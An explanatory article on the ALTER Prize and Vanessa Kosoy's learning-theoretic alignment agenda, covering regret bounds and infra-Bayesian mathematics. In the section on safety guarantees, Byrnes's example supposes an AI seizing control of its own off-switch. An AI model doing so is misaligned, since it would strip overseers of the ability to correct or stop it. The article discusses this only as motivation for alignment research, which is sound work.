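# The ALTER Prize for the Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Agenda (2022–2023)

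## The prize and the research agenda it was meant to advance

The ALTER Prize was a contest for mathematical research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people want them to. The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli non-profit, announced it on 17 September 2022. ALTER offered 50,000 US dollars for the best substantial contribution to Vanessa Kosoy's research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda. Individuals and teams could submit work before 1 October 2023. The organisers received one entry, judged it insufficient, and awarded no prize.

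Kosoy, who wrote the announcement, said her main reason for the contest was to find and hire people who could advance the agenda with little guidance.

### ALTER and Vanessa Kosoy

ALTER was new when it offered the prize. Kosoy introduced it in *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda* (April 2022) as a charity for causes that bear on the long-term future, with David Manheim as director and herself on the board. By mid-2022 it had incorporated as an *amutah*, the Israeli legal form for a non-profit, and planned to build up academic and policy work in Israel on catastrophic risks (ALTER 2022). Its main work has since become AI policy, and ALTER (2026) described Kosoy's research team as substantively separate. The "AI Safety Prize" that ALTER runs for research done in Israel is a different competition.

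Kosoy has a degree in mathematics and worked for years in the software industry, mostly on computer vision. She told Will Petillo in an interview that she began alignment research in her free time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, then supported her work, and the Long-Term Future Fund did so later. She is now research lead at CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, and a doctoral student at the Technion. She first set out the learning-theoretic agenda in a 2018 essay, which won $7,500 in an earlier alignment contest.

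### Why start with agents

Kosoy uses "agent" to mean a system that has goals, learns a detailed model of the world and uses the model to make long-term plans. Humans are agents in this sense, and she concentrates on agents because any AI able to outmanoeuvre humans would be one too. Her updated account of the programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), traces the catastrophes to be prevented to AIs that plan well in pursuit of the wrong goal. She thinks the remedy also requires an agent, because an AI too weak to do harm would not stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. Protection would have to come from an AI that plans comparably well and has the right goal.

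Mathematically, a capable agent need not be benevolent. One can describe an agent as an optimiser and its values as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and an optimiser can maximise any such function. Human values correspond to a tiny fraction of those functions. Kosoy adds a point from the alignment researcher Nate Soares, that enough brute-force search tends to produce capable agents, as evolution did, but nothing comparable favours agents that share human values.

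She argues that testing alone will not be enough, because a trend measured on existing systems can break when the systems grow or the algorithms change, and without a theory nobody can tell where. Developers can patch small failures after they happen, but they would have no chance to patch one that killed everyone.

Her broadest argument applies to every open question about agency. If an AI lacks some aspect of agency that nobody understands, she argues, it is probably too weak to protect humanity. If it has that aspect for reasons its builders cannot explain, it is probably misaligned. The argument depends heavily on both of these probabilities. Engineers have often built things that worked before anyone could explain them, so the argument requires alignment to be so hard to achieve that one unexplained component usually makes an AI misaligned. Someone who thinks that training on human data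 already pushes an AI towards human values would reject that assumption. Petillo put a version of this objection to Kosoy, who agreed that human data helps. But she answered that an AI strong enough to act as a defence would have to plan far beyond anything in its training data, and that it is extremely unclear whether it would still behave well when it did so.

### Environment, policy, reward and regret

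The agenda takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn to act well in unfamiliar surroundings. A gambling machine with two levers is enough to introduce the terms.

The *environment* is the rule that determines what the agent observes after each action, usually with some randomness. Here the left lever pays a coin 80% of the time and the right lever 30%. The *reward* is what the agent tries to accumulate, in this case coins. A *policy* is a complete rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far, such as "pull each lever ten times, then stay with whichever paid more".

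*Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the environment it is in. If V(π, e) stands for the expected total reward of policy π in environment e, then

Regret(π, e) = max over π′ of V(π′, e) − V(π, e).

The best policy on the gambling machine pulls the left lever every time. The ten trial pulls of the right lever each cost half a coin on average, so exploration alone produces a regret of 5 coins. If bad luck in the trial makes the agent settle on the wrong lever, every later pull adds another half coin of regret.

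A regret bound is a proven upper limit on this loss. How fast the limit grows matters most. If the limit is √T coins after T steps, an agent loses at most 10 coins in 100 steps, or 0.1 per step, and at most 100 coins in 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step. Its average performance therefore approaches the best possible as the number of steps grows.

A set of environments is *learnable* if a single way of acting, chosen without knowing which environment the agent is in, makes regret per step shrink toward zero in all of them. The set of all two-lever machines is learnable because the agent can keep testing both levers, but less and less often. Kosoy's formal definition uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. Total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A set is then learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose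 regret tends to zero in every environment in the set as γ approaches 1 and the agent becomes more patient.

### A safety guarantee as a theorem

A regret bound guarantees an algorithm's performance, but whether it also guarantees safety depends on what the algorithm is scored on. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes gives a deliberately silly example in which an algorithm scores points by not killing anyone, so a proof that it scores well is also a proof that it will not kill many people. The main task is to find a criterion that would make an AI safe, and then an algorithm that provably meets it.

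Byrnes explains one of Kosoy's proposals, the "Hippocratic principle". An AI that follows it does not make things worse, by the user's own expectations, than if she had carried on alone. In his example, the AI and the user share one keyboard, and at each step the AI either acts or lets her act. Suppose that the user, working alone, has at most a 1% chance of causing a disaster in the next hour. The AI draws five samples from its model of what she might do and carries out the one it rates highest. Each sample has at most a 1% chance of being disastrous, so the chance that the AI picks a disastrous one is at most 5%, however badly it rates them. An AI free to search through all possible plans would have no such limit. The AI takes over only when it can show that the expected gain outweighs the added risk. The 5% limit assumes that the AI's model of the user is accurate, so a full proof also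 needs a bound on the model's errors, which would have to come from learning theory.

Such a theorem sets an upper limit on the loss in every environment in a given set, provided certain assumptions hold. This narrows the argument to whether the assumptions are true of the actual machine, but it does not bring certainty. Kosoy compares this with cryptography, where a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses a birthday as a password.

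Byrnes distrusts how much a proof of this kind would cover. An AI that seized control of its own off-switch would presumably score badly, so a regret bound would rule out that behaviour without any reference to off-switches in the proof, which seems too easy to him. Kosoy replied that proofs in cryptography also cover every attack within their assumptions without listing any, and that these proofs take hard work. This answers Byrnes's suspicion of a trick but not his second objection, that for algorithms capable enough to matter, there may be no regret bound to prove until somebody has dealt with such failures one by one.

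### Where existing learning theory stops

Learning theory already has many regret bounds, but Kosoy argues that their assumptions exclude the real world. She starts from AIXI, a model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI assigns a weight to every environment that a computer program could generate, with more weight on simpler ones, and maximises expected reward. No computer can run it. Researchers have efficient algorithms with proven bounds only for environments that are small or have a special structure, and these are too simple to describe the world an advanced AI would act in.

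AIXI also lacks the right kind of guarantee. It does as well as possible on average over a vast collection of possible worlds. Because people live in only one world, the guarantee should hold in each world separately, as a regret bound does.

No agent can have such a bound over all computable environments, because some contain traps, which are irreversible state transitions that permanently lower the available reward. For example, suppose that in one environment, choosing action A first gives a reward of 0 per step forever and choosing action B first gives a reward of 1, while in a second environment these rewards are swapped. An agent that chooses A with probability p loses an average of p per step in the first environment and 1 − p in the second, so in at least one of them it loses at least half the available reward on average, however long it runs. Most known bounds avoid this problem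 by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent can start again.

Learning can be slow even in environments without traps. Kosoy describes an environment that gives a reward only when the agent types the right password. A password of 20 binary digits contains only 20 bits of information and takes 20 keystrokes to type, but there are 1,048,576 possibilities, so an agent without a hint needs about half a million attempts on average. Therefore, no bound can depend only modestly on how much there is to learn and how quickly the agent can move around.

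Another difficulty is *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. If an agent considers only slot machines with fixed odds, the assumption holds when the odds really are fixed but fails when the machine adjusts them in response to the player's behavior. It fails for any agent in the real world, because the world contains the computer on which the agent runs, and often other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob simulates Alice, neither calculation ends. Theorists know a good deal about learning without realizability for tasks such as classification, but much less for reinforcement learning.

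One solution is to let a hypothesis leave part of the world unspecified. Imagine an endless string of bits, and an agent that knows every odd-numbered bit is zero. It knows nothing about the even-numbered bits, so it does not even assign them a probability of one half, as it would for fair coin tosses. Uncertainty with no single assigned probability is called *Knightian uncertainty*. The agent's hypothesis about the odd bits can be exactly true even if the even ones come from a process too complicated for it to simulate. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, builds on this idea by having the agent plan for the worst case among the possibilities left open. Infradistributions are the theory's most general form of belief. Kosoy complains that people often mistake infra-Bayesianism for the whole agenda, though it is only one part.

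### Can the theory reach real AI systems?

The main doubt about the programme is whether theorems about idealised agents will ever apply to working AI systems. Companies build AI with deep learning, and Kosoy herself says that nobody has a good mathematical account of why deep learning works.

She gave Petillo three ways it could. Somebody may develop a theory of deep learning, or at least well-supported conjectures, and combine it with the theory of agents. Or the theory of agents may lead to new algorithms that replace deep learning and that people understand from the start. Failing both, designers could reason by analogy, as they did when they modelled deep Q-learning, which uses neural networks, on simple Q-learning, for which a mathematical theory exists. Her own example shows how little the last route promises. Simple Q-learning satisfies a regret bound, she told Byrnes, but about the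 deep version "we can't prove much", so the analogy can guide a designer but doesn't provide a guarantee. In a comment on Byrnes's essay she claimed that deep reinforcement learning satisfies such bounds too, under assumptions about the world that nobody can yet write down. If she is right, the guarantee is missing because researchers don't yet know enough to state it, and that might change.

Petillo also asked why researchers should not simply collect data on the systems in use and correct their theories accordingly. Kosoy answered that nobody can reliably extrapolate from data without an underlying theory. With models fitted to existing AIs, researchers see one step ahead and miss a cliff three steps away, so the correction may come too late. She added that algorithms are mathematical objects, so theorists can study them without waiting for data. She wants experiments as well, but considers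 theory the neglected side. Petillo later asked how AI differs from climate change, a danger for which people can point to evidence before the worst has happened. Kosoy replied that climate science has a good theory. Physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. Without that explanation, there would be only a correlation between two curves, and people could argue about its meaning forever. She thinks the debate about AI is in that state.

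This argument gives good reason to want the theory but less reason to expect it in time. In the interview, Kosoy said that AI that threatens human survival was "multiple decades" away, while MIRI had turned to policy work because its people thought there was too little time left for foundational research. In her 2023 article, she was optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution but much less sure that it would arrive soon enough, and she acknowledged that most of the work lay ahead. Soares had argued that adding researchers to an alignment programme does little to speed it up. Kosoy thought hers was an exception because it had many problems that people could work on in parallel, and the prize was one of her attempts to find those people.

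### Timeline

- **2018:** Kosoy publishes the essay that sets out the learning-theoretic agenda.
- **19 April 2022:** Kosoy advertises a job at ALTER for a mathematician to work on the agenda.
- **17 September 2022:** ALTER announces the prize.
- **January 2023:** ALTER lists the prize among its plans for the year.
- **19 April 2023:** Kosoy publishes her updated account of the agenda, partly as a resource for contestants, with a little over five months left.
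- **1 October 2023:** The contest closes.
- **After the close:** In answer to a reader's question under the announcement, the organisers report exactly one submission and no award.

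## The mathematics an entrant had to know

Entrants who wanted to submit a result in infra-Bayesianism first had to learn a theory that no textbook covered. Kosoy and Appel published it as a series of posts that began in August 2020 with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, signed "Diffractor and Vanessa" (Diffractor is Appel's pen name). The second post, *Basic Inframeasure Theory*, contains the main definitions and the update rule. The prize organisers named the post as one of their benchmarks for a substantial contribution.

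### Sets of probabilities

An ordinary belief is a single probability distribution, which gives each possible outcome a number so that the numbers add up to 1. An infra-Bayesian belief is, in the simplest case, a set of distributions. On the podcast AXRP in March 2021, Kosoy gave an example with two possible outcomes. A distribution is then one number, the probability of the first outcome, and a set of distributions could be the interval from 0.3 to 0.45. The agent considers every number in the interval possible and has no view on which are more likely.

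A *credal set* is a closed, convex set of distributions. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, here the values 0.3 and 0.45. Convex means that it includes every weighted average of its members, so one interval qualifies but two separate intervals do not.

A richer example is an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. If q is the probability of drawing black, the probability of drawing red is 1/3 and that of drawing yellow is 2/3 − q. The agent's credal set contains every distribution with q between 0 and 2/3.

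To compare bets, the agent works out the expected payoff of each one under the least favourable distribution in the set. If f gives a payoff between 0 and 1 for each outcome, its worst-case expectation is

h(f) = min over p in the credal set of E_p[f],

where E_p[f] is the ordinary expected payoff under p. A bet that pays 1 on red is worth 1/3. A bet on black is worth 0, because there may be no black balls, and a bet on yellow is worth 0 for the same reason. But a bet that pays 1/2 on black and 1/2 on yellow is worth 1/3, because those two colours together always have probability 2/3. The agent gains by hedging. In mathematical terms h is *concave*, which means that the average of two bets is worth at least the average of their values. With a single distribution the two are always equal, and h is *linear*.

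Requiring the set to be closed and convex changes none of these values. The expected payoff changes linearly between any two distributions, so it is always lowest at one of the two, and adding the distributions in between never lowers the worst-case expected payoff.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why the agent couldn't average everything in the set and use the result as an ordinary belief. Kosoy answered that the average is itself a single distribution, with definite predictions about things the agent knows nothing about. In the earlier bit-string example, averaging would force the agent to put a probability on every even-numbered bit. The agent can compute only with fairly simple distributions, so it would end up certain that the whole string is fairly simple, which may be false.

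### Why ordinary updating fails

Statisticians and economists knew about sets of probabilities long before 2020. Updating them on new evidence is difficult, as the urn example shows.

Suppose the agent can choose one of two bets. The first pays 1 on black or yellow and is worth 2/3. The second pays 1 on red or yellow, so its expected payoff is 1/3 + (2/3 − q), or 1 − q. This is lowest when there are no yellow balls and q is 2/3, so the second bet is worth 1/3 and the agent takes the first.

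Somebody now draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. Both bets would have paid on yellow, so the first is now a bet on black and the second a bet on red. The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately. Red has probability (1/3)/(1/3 + q), which falls from 1 to 1/3 as q increases, and black has probability q/(1/3 + q), which rises from 0 to 2/3. In the worst case, red is worth 1/3 and black is worth 0, so the agent wants to swap the first bet for the second.

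The agent has no good reason to change its mind, since it knew in advance that it might hear this announcement and the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow. It changes its mind because the worst case for black is an urn with no black balls, in which two-thirds of the balls are yellow. Before the draw, the agent counted those yellow balls as wins for the first bet, but after the announcement it ignores them.

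Kosoy noted on AXRP that an agent can avoid the problem by fixing its whole policy in advance and never updating. She and Appel wanted an update rule that leads to the same decisions, a property they call *dynamic consistency*. This means that if one course of action looks better than another after an observation, it must also have looked better from the start.

Other anomalies of this kind were already known, including dilation, in which a range of probabilities widens whatever the evidence turns out to be. Wheeler (2021), in *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities*, writes that the established theory of worst-case expectations avoids the other anomalies under debate but not dilation, and that the theory's traditional problem is complexity.

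### The infra-Bayesian update

Kosoy and Appel repair the update by having the agent remember two more things. One is how well each distribution predicted the evidence. If distribution A gave an observation probability 0.5 and distribution B gave it 0.01, rescaling both to add up to 1 would discard the fact that A did 50 times better, so they leave the totals at 0.5 and 0.01. An object like this, whose numbers need not add up to 1, is called a *measure*.

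The agent also remembers, as a single number b, the reward it could have expected if the observation had been different. Each distribution in the original set becomes a pair (m, b), where m is a measure. The value of a payoff f under the pair is m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of the payoffs weighted by m.

In the urn, the announcement "not yellow" leaves a measure of 1/3 on red and q on black. Yellow would have paid 1, so b is 2/3 − q. A bet on black is now worth q + (2/3 − q) = 2/3 for every q. A bet on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − q), which can be as low as 1/3, so the agent keeps the bet on black that it chose before the draw.

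The general formula in *Basic Inframeasure Theory* uses two functions. L(x) is the probability that outcome x would produce the observation, so in this example it is 1 for red and black and 0 for yellow. The function g gives the payoff the agent would have received without the observation, which is 1 on yellow. Kosoy and Appel combine a payoff f with g by writing

f ★ g = L·f + (1 − L)·g,

which equals f where the observation occurs and g where it does not. The updated value of f is then

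[h(f ★ g) − h(0 ★ g)] / [h(1 ★ g) − h(0 ★ g)].

For the urn, the four quantities are:

- 0 ★ g pays only on yellow. There may be no yellow balls, so its value is 0.
- 1 ★ g pays on every colour, so its value is 1.
- For a bet on black, f ★ g pays on black or yellow and has value 2/3.
- For a bet on red, f ★ g pays on red or yellow and has value 1/3.

Black is therefore worth (2/3 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 2/3, and red is worth (1/3 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1/3.

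The result depends on g, even when the evidence is the same. If the agent would have received nothing on yellow, then g is 0 and the denominator is the worst-case value of "red or black", which is 1/3. Red is now worth (1/3)/(1/3) = 1 and black is worth 0/(1/3) = 0, because the worst case for this agent is an urn without black balls. For an agent that would have won on yellow, the worst case is an urn without yellow balls, where the other 60 are all black.

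With a single distribution, g makes no difference. If the urn is known to hold 30 balls of each colour, black is worth (2/3 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 1/2 when yellow pays and (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2 when it does not, which is the answer Bayes' rule gives.

The denominator measures how much is still at stake after the observation. It is zero when, in the worst case, nothing the agent does matters any more. The update then fails, as Bayes' rule fails after an event of probability zero.

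Kosoy and Appel's example involves actions as well as bets. An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent does not know which environment it is in, and it plans to say "tails" if it sees tails.

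Now the coin lands heads. If the agent updates each environment separately, both answers look equally bad, since each earns 0 in one of the two environments. But the agent's plan for the coin landing tails was worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. When the agent includes these amounts, answering "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while answering "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The agent says "tails" because its worst case is 0.5 instead of 0.25, which matches the best plan it could have made before the toss.

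### The definition of an infradistribution

Definition 7 of *Basic Inframeasure Theory* describes which sets of pairs can serve as beliefs. The outcomes form a compact metric space X, such as any finite set. The pairs are *sa-measures*, short for signed affine measures. In an sa-measure (m, b), the measure m may be negative in places if b is at least the size of m's total negative part, so m(f) + b is never negative for a payoff f between 0 and 1.

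For a set H of sa-measures, write E_H(f) for the lowest value of m(f) + b over H (strictly, the infimum). H is an infradistribution if it meets seven conditions:

1. H is not empty.
2. H is closed.
3. H is convex.
4. H is *upper complete*: adding any sa-measure to a member of H gives another member.
5. Every minimal point of H has a measure with no negative part. A minimal point is a member that is not the sum of another member and a nonzero sa-measure.
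6. E_H(f) is uniformly continuous in f, so small changes in the payoff cause only small changes in its value.
7. E_H(0) = 0 and E_H(1) = 1.

A set that meets only the first six is an *inframeasure*. The seventh condition corresponds to the rule that probabilities add up to 1.

The fourth condition, upper completeness, puts into the set every pair that can't affect a decision, as in the urn example. After the update with g = 1, an urn without yellow balls gives the pair with 1/3 on red, 2/3 on black and b = 0. An urn without black balls gives 1/3 on red, 0 on black and b = 2/3. The second pair equals the first plus an sa-measure with −2/3 on black and b = 2/3, so its value is never lower than the first pair's for any payoff between 0 and 1, and it can't affect a decision. The same holds for every urn in between, so the updated infradistribution has just one minimal point, the ordinary distribution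 with 1/3 on red and 2/3 on black. Kosoy and Appel proved that two different sets that meet the first four conditions must give some payoff a different value, so each pattern of behaviour corresponds to exactly one set.

They also proved that one can describe an infradistribution without pairs, using only the values it gives to payoffs. It is then a function h that is concave and uniformly continuous, never assigns a larger payoff a lower value than a smaller one, and satisfies h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Each description determines the other through Legendre-Fenchel duality, a classical tool. An ordinary distribution has the same properties and is also linear. This is why so much of probability theory has an infra-Bayesian counterpart, and why Kosoy prefers this description. According to the *infra-Bayesianism* page on nLab, an online mathematics reference, infradistributions generalise credal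 sets, which in turn generalise probability distributions.

Kosoy and Appel claim novelty for the extra data that makes updating consistent and for the connection to reinforcement learning. They expected that convex analysts had already proved their first three theorems in more general form, and they learned of the existing work on sets of probabilities after developing their own.

### What the theory buys

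The benefit comes when realizability fails. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), the opening part of an introduction by Brittany Gelb, shows how badly an ordinary Bayesian learner can then do. The learner watches coin flips and assumes the coin has a fixed bias, with every bias equally likely. After k heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). If heads and tails alternate, this probability settles near 1/2, which is tolerable. The learner does worse if the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven flips it has seen five heads, so it gives heads a probability of 6/9, and eight tails follow. At the end of every run, it favors the side that has just stopped coming up, and it takes longer each time to correct the mistake.

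A policy that succeeds in a broad set of environments can still fail badly outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (David Matolcsi, 2023) gives an example. An agent has a good action and a bad one, and its hypotheses are slot machines with fixed odds. It plays the bad action as long as its observations strictly alternate between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to the good one when the pattern breaks. On any of these slot machines the pattern soon breaks, so the policy has very low regret under every hypothesis. In a world where the observations always alternate, the agent plays the bad action forever. A broader set of hypotheses would include that world, but Matolcsi constructs a similar failure for a much broader set, using a sequence that marks the numbers not divisible by any square greater than 1. He admits that the policy is contrived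 and that training might never produce it, but a proof that an agent will perform well outside its hypotheses has to rule it out.

An infra-Bayesian agent can rule it out with a hypothesis that leaves the observations entirely open. For a set S of environments, let W(π, S) be the lowest expected reward of policy π in any of them. Regret then becomes

Regret(π, S) = max over π′ of W(π′, S) − W(π, S).

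If S contains every possible sequence of observations, it contains the alternating one. Matolcsi's policy does badly on that sequence, while a policy that always plays the good action does well on every sequence in S. Matolcsi's policy therefore has high regret for S, so an agent that learns S cannot follow it.

In general, the agent has a prior over many such sets. If the sets are jointly learnable and the true environment belongs to one of them, a sufficiently patient agent earns at least about as much as the best policy can guarantee across that set. The agent therefore needs only a partial description of the world, as long as it is true and specific enough to be useful. If the set contains every environment, the guarantee may be worthless.

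Gelb considers such partial descriptions necessary because no agent can use a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has. One commenter objected that a learner can sometimes identify a rule without being able to run it. Suppose an unknown rule labels each network of points with the size of either its largest fully connected group or its largest group with no connections. Both sizes are hard to compute for large networks. But if the learner submits a network of n points that are all connected to each other, the label will be n under the first rule and 1 under the second. Another commenter agreed but thought such cases rare. A learner that starts with little knowledge needs a very broad set of hypotheses, and it is hard to believe that such a set could both be feasible to learn and include an exact description of the universe.

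Gelb also describes a bet against Omega, an opponent who can predict the agent. There are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega asks one of them, and the agent may bet on the answer, winning 1.1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. A Bayesian agent always bets, because some answer seems to have at least an even chance, which makes the bet worth at least 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05. But Omega knows what the agent would answer to each question and asks one it would get wrong, if there is one. The agent therefore wins only when it would be right about both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, so its real expectation is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475. An infra-Bayesian agent's credal set includes every way Omega might choose the question. In the worst case betting loses money, so the agent declines.

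Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, also involves a predictor like Omega. An agent faces two boxes, one closed and one holding $1,000, and can take either the closed box or both. Omega has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Simple worst-case planning leads the agent to take both boxes, since the closed one may be empty and taking both guarantees at least $1,000.

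Kosoy and Appel change the answer by adding a rule that a wrong prediction leads to a state of infinite reward, which they call Nirvana. The rule is consistent with the agent's observations because the agent never sees Omega predict wrongly. The worst case is now a correct prediction, which yields $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one box. Kosoy told Filan that the rule began as an ad hoc device. She and Appel later replaced it by representing an impossible event as an empty set of distributions, over which the minimum is infinite by convention.

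Kosoy and Appel's method requires that outcomes never depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. This rules out a version of the puzzle in which the agent can see into both boxes, and Omega fills the big one only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the $1,000 behind. If Omega expects the agent to take both, it leaves the big box empty, so the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never occurs. Kosoy thinks it reasonable to exclude such puzzles as unfair, since one can always invent a problem that punishes a particular kind of agent.

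### What it costs

The most obvious drawback of planning for the worst case is pessimism. In a comment on the introduction to the sequence, a reader imagined an agent that is using a gambling machine and cannot rule out a meteor crashing through the ceiling. Planning for the worst case might make it think only about the meteor. Appel replied that this depends on where the uncertainty lies. Suppose the agent gives 95% probability to the machine working normally and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything could happen. Under the second hypothesis, every action has a worst-case value of 0, so an action worth 0.8 on the working machine is worth 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 overall, and one worth 0.3 is worth 0.285. The ranking of the actions does not change, so the agent can ignore the meteor.

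The commenter answered that some actions, such as a tearful goodbye, keep their value even if a meteor is coming. Appel agreed that an agent with full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor would spend a lot of time on goodbyes. If only an unlikely hypothesis includes the meteor, the agent would take small precautions, such as calling its parents. The pessimism is therefore tolerable if the agent has good hypotheses and sensible weights for them, but the theory of updating does not supply these.

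The update rule also requires the agent to know its payoffs. In the urn example, the same announcement led to opposite beliefs depending on what yellow would have paid. An infra-Bayesian generally cannot update first and decide later what to care about, as a Bayesian can, because the update depends on g.

Computation is another difficulty, because the agent has to search for the best policy and find the worst environment for each policy it considers. Matolcsi points out that finding the best policy for a given prior is usually intractable even in classical theory, so he expects practical algorithms to achieve low regret without being optimal. He also notes that infra-Bayesianism does not address traps, which remain an open problem in both theories. Five months into the contest, he judged that the general guarantees anyone could prove for infra-Bayesian agents were "pretty weak", although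 the theory plausibly brought the question closer to an answer. Kosoy had said in 2021 that she and Appel had concrete regret bounds only for toy settings, so contestants had few finished proofs to use as models.

### Is it only game theory?

In March 2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that much of the mathematics was unnecessary. His *$500 Bounty/Contest* describes an infra-Bayesian agent as an ordinary Bayesian agent that imagines an adversary in its environment. The agent chooses a policy to maximise its reward and the adversary chooses the environment to minimise it, so this is a standard two-player zero-sum game. In the urn example, the agent picks a bet and the adversary picks the number of black balls. The set of distributions is convex because the adversary can choose at random between two urns. Wentworth thought Kosoy and Appel had used measure theory to "rederive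 a bunch of game theory", and he offered money for a translation into game-theoretic terms.

Kosoy largely accepts the comparison. According to a comment under Wentworth's post, she said in person that the game-theoretic view basically works and that she had a result showing the equivalence. She also told Filan that infra-Bayesian agents trivially play zero-sum games optimally, because they already model their situation as one.

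The comparison also covers the update rule. An agent that fixes its whole policy in advance makes the same choices without updating, so the pairs (m, b) are a way to resume the game in the middle. Learning is harder to reduce to a single game. An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many sets of environments, each of which limits the adversary differently, and it must learn from experience which limits hold. It assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. Identifying the game does not establish how quickly the agent can learn the rest, which is a question about regret bounds. Kosoy also expected results beyond zero-sum games, such as that infra-Bayesian agents playing against one another would settle on strategies that each could justify by some reasonable belief about the others.

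Wentworth's objection therefore applies more to the presentation than to the research. This was mostly good for contestants, since someone who knew game theory already understood much of the basic theory and could learn the functional analysis later.

### Prerequisites

The subjects an entrant needed to know depended on the question. Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023) recommends textbooks, and often particular chapters, which correspond roughly to the eligible topics as follows.

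| Topic | Mathematics | Suggested reading |
|---|---|---|
| Infradistributions and updating | Measure theory, functional analysis | Durrett on probability, chapters 4–6; Kreyszig on functional analysis, chapters 1–4 |
| Regret bounds and traps | Reinforcement learning theory | Lattimore and Szepesvári, *Bandit Algorithms*, parts II, III, V and VIII; Jaksch, Ortner and Auer's 2010 paper on near-optimal regret bounds |
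| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Computability, complexity theory | Goldreich on computational complexity, chapters 1, 2, 5 and 10; Hindley on the lambda calculus |
| Intelligence and values | Computability, theory of universal agents | Hutter, *Universal Artificial Intelligence* |
| Several agents | Game theory, online learning | Karlin and Peres, *Game Theory, Alive*; Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, chapter 7 |

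The list also includes category theory, information theory and tree automata. Kosoy warned that she had not read every book from cover to cover and that better sources might exist.

An entrant needed measure theory and functional analysis because an agent's history can go on forever. There are infinitely many such histories, and the theory has to define when two distributions over them are close. *Basic Inframeasure Theory* treats two environments as close if they behave alike for a very long time, even if they differ completely afterwards. This definition suits an agent that cares less about distant rewards, and it allows the duality theorem to hold.

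Some of this mathematics was avoidable. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb's full introduction, defines regret and learnability using only credal sets, without sa-measures. No such introduction existed in 2022. If one had, a specialist in bandit problems (learning problems like the gambling machine) could have started there.

### Learning materials

When the contest opened in September 2022, the main text was still the 2020 sequence. Kosoy and Appel had warned that its concepts build on one another as in a mathematics textbook, and that nobody could read it in one sitting. One reader called it their favourite work of 2020 on the foundations of agency but said they did not actually understand it. Kosoy and Appel offered a group reading on a chat server. Appel had also written exercises that let readers rebuild much of the theory, but shared them privately because few people had tested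 them.

Entrants had a few easier introductions. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021), published on 20 January, is a long summary that describes the original as dense and mathematically advanced. Kosoy's AXRP interview of 10 March 2021 covers the main ideas without formulas, including the reason for the constant b. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, which explains realizability and the decision puzzles, appeared on 26 May 2022, less than four months before the contest.

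More material appeared while the contest was running. Matolcsi published his comparison with classical theory on 28 February 2023, and Kosoy published an overview of the whole agenda on 19 April. A week later Matolcsi posted *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism*. It contains no mathematics, but Wentworth called it the best conceptual explanation he had seen in *Result Of The Bounty/Contest* (2023). *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, a 12,000-word technical account, appeared on 1 August, leaving newcomers two months to read it and prove a new result.

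Kosoy published the reading list on 9 November 2023, 39 days after the deadline. She had previously sent it to people who asked, so a contestant could have obtained a copy by writing to her. Her *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* came out on 27 October 2024, more than a year after the deadline. She had recorded them for researchers she was mentoring, and they do not cover physicalism. Kosoy and Appel now recommend Gelb's 2025 introduction over their own sequence, which they say uses obsolete notation and was not designed for teaching. For people who lack the background, Kosoy added *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment researchers* in October 2025, with notes and homework.

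## The eligible questions in infra-Bayesian theory

ALTER listed eight topics for submissions. Five apply infra-Bayesianism or game theory to agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such agents run on physical hardware, deal with other agents and have limited time to think. Of these five, only the topic on superrationality referred to specific conjectures, so contestants who chose one of the other four also had to find a statement worth proving.

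### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Most mathematical models of agents put a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment, with actions crossing in one direction and observations in the other. But a real AI runs on a computer inside its environment, where people built it and can modify it or switch it off. Researchers at MIRI use the name *naturalized induction* for the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it.

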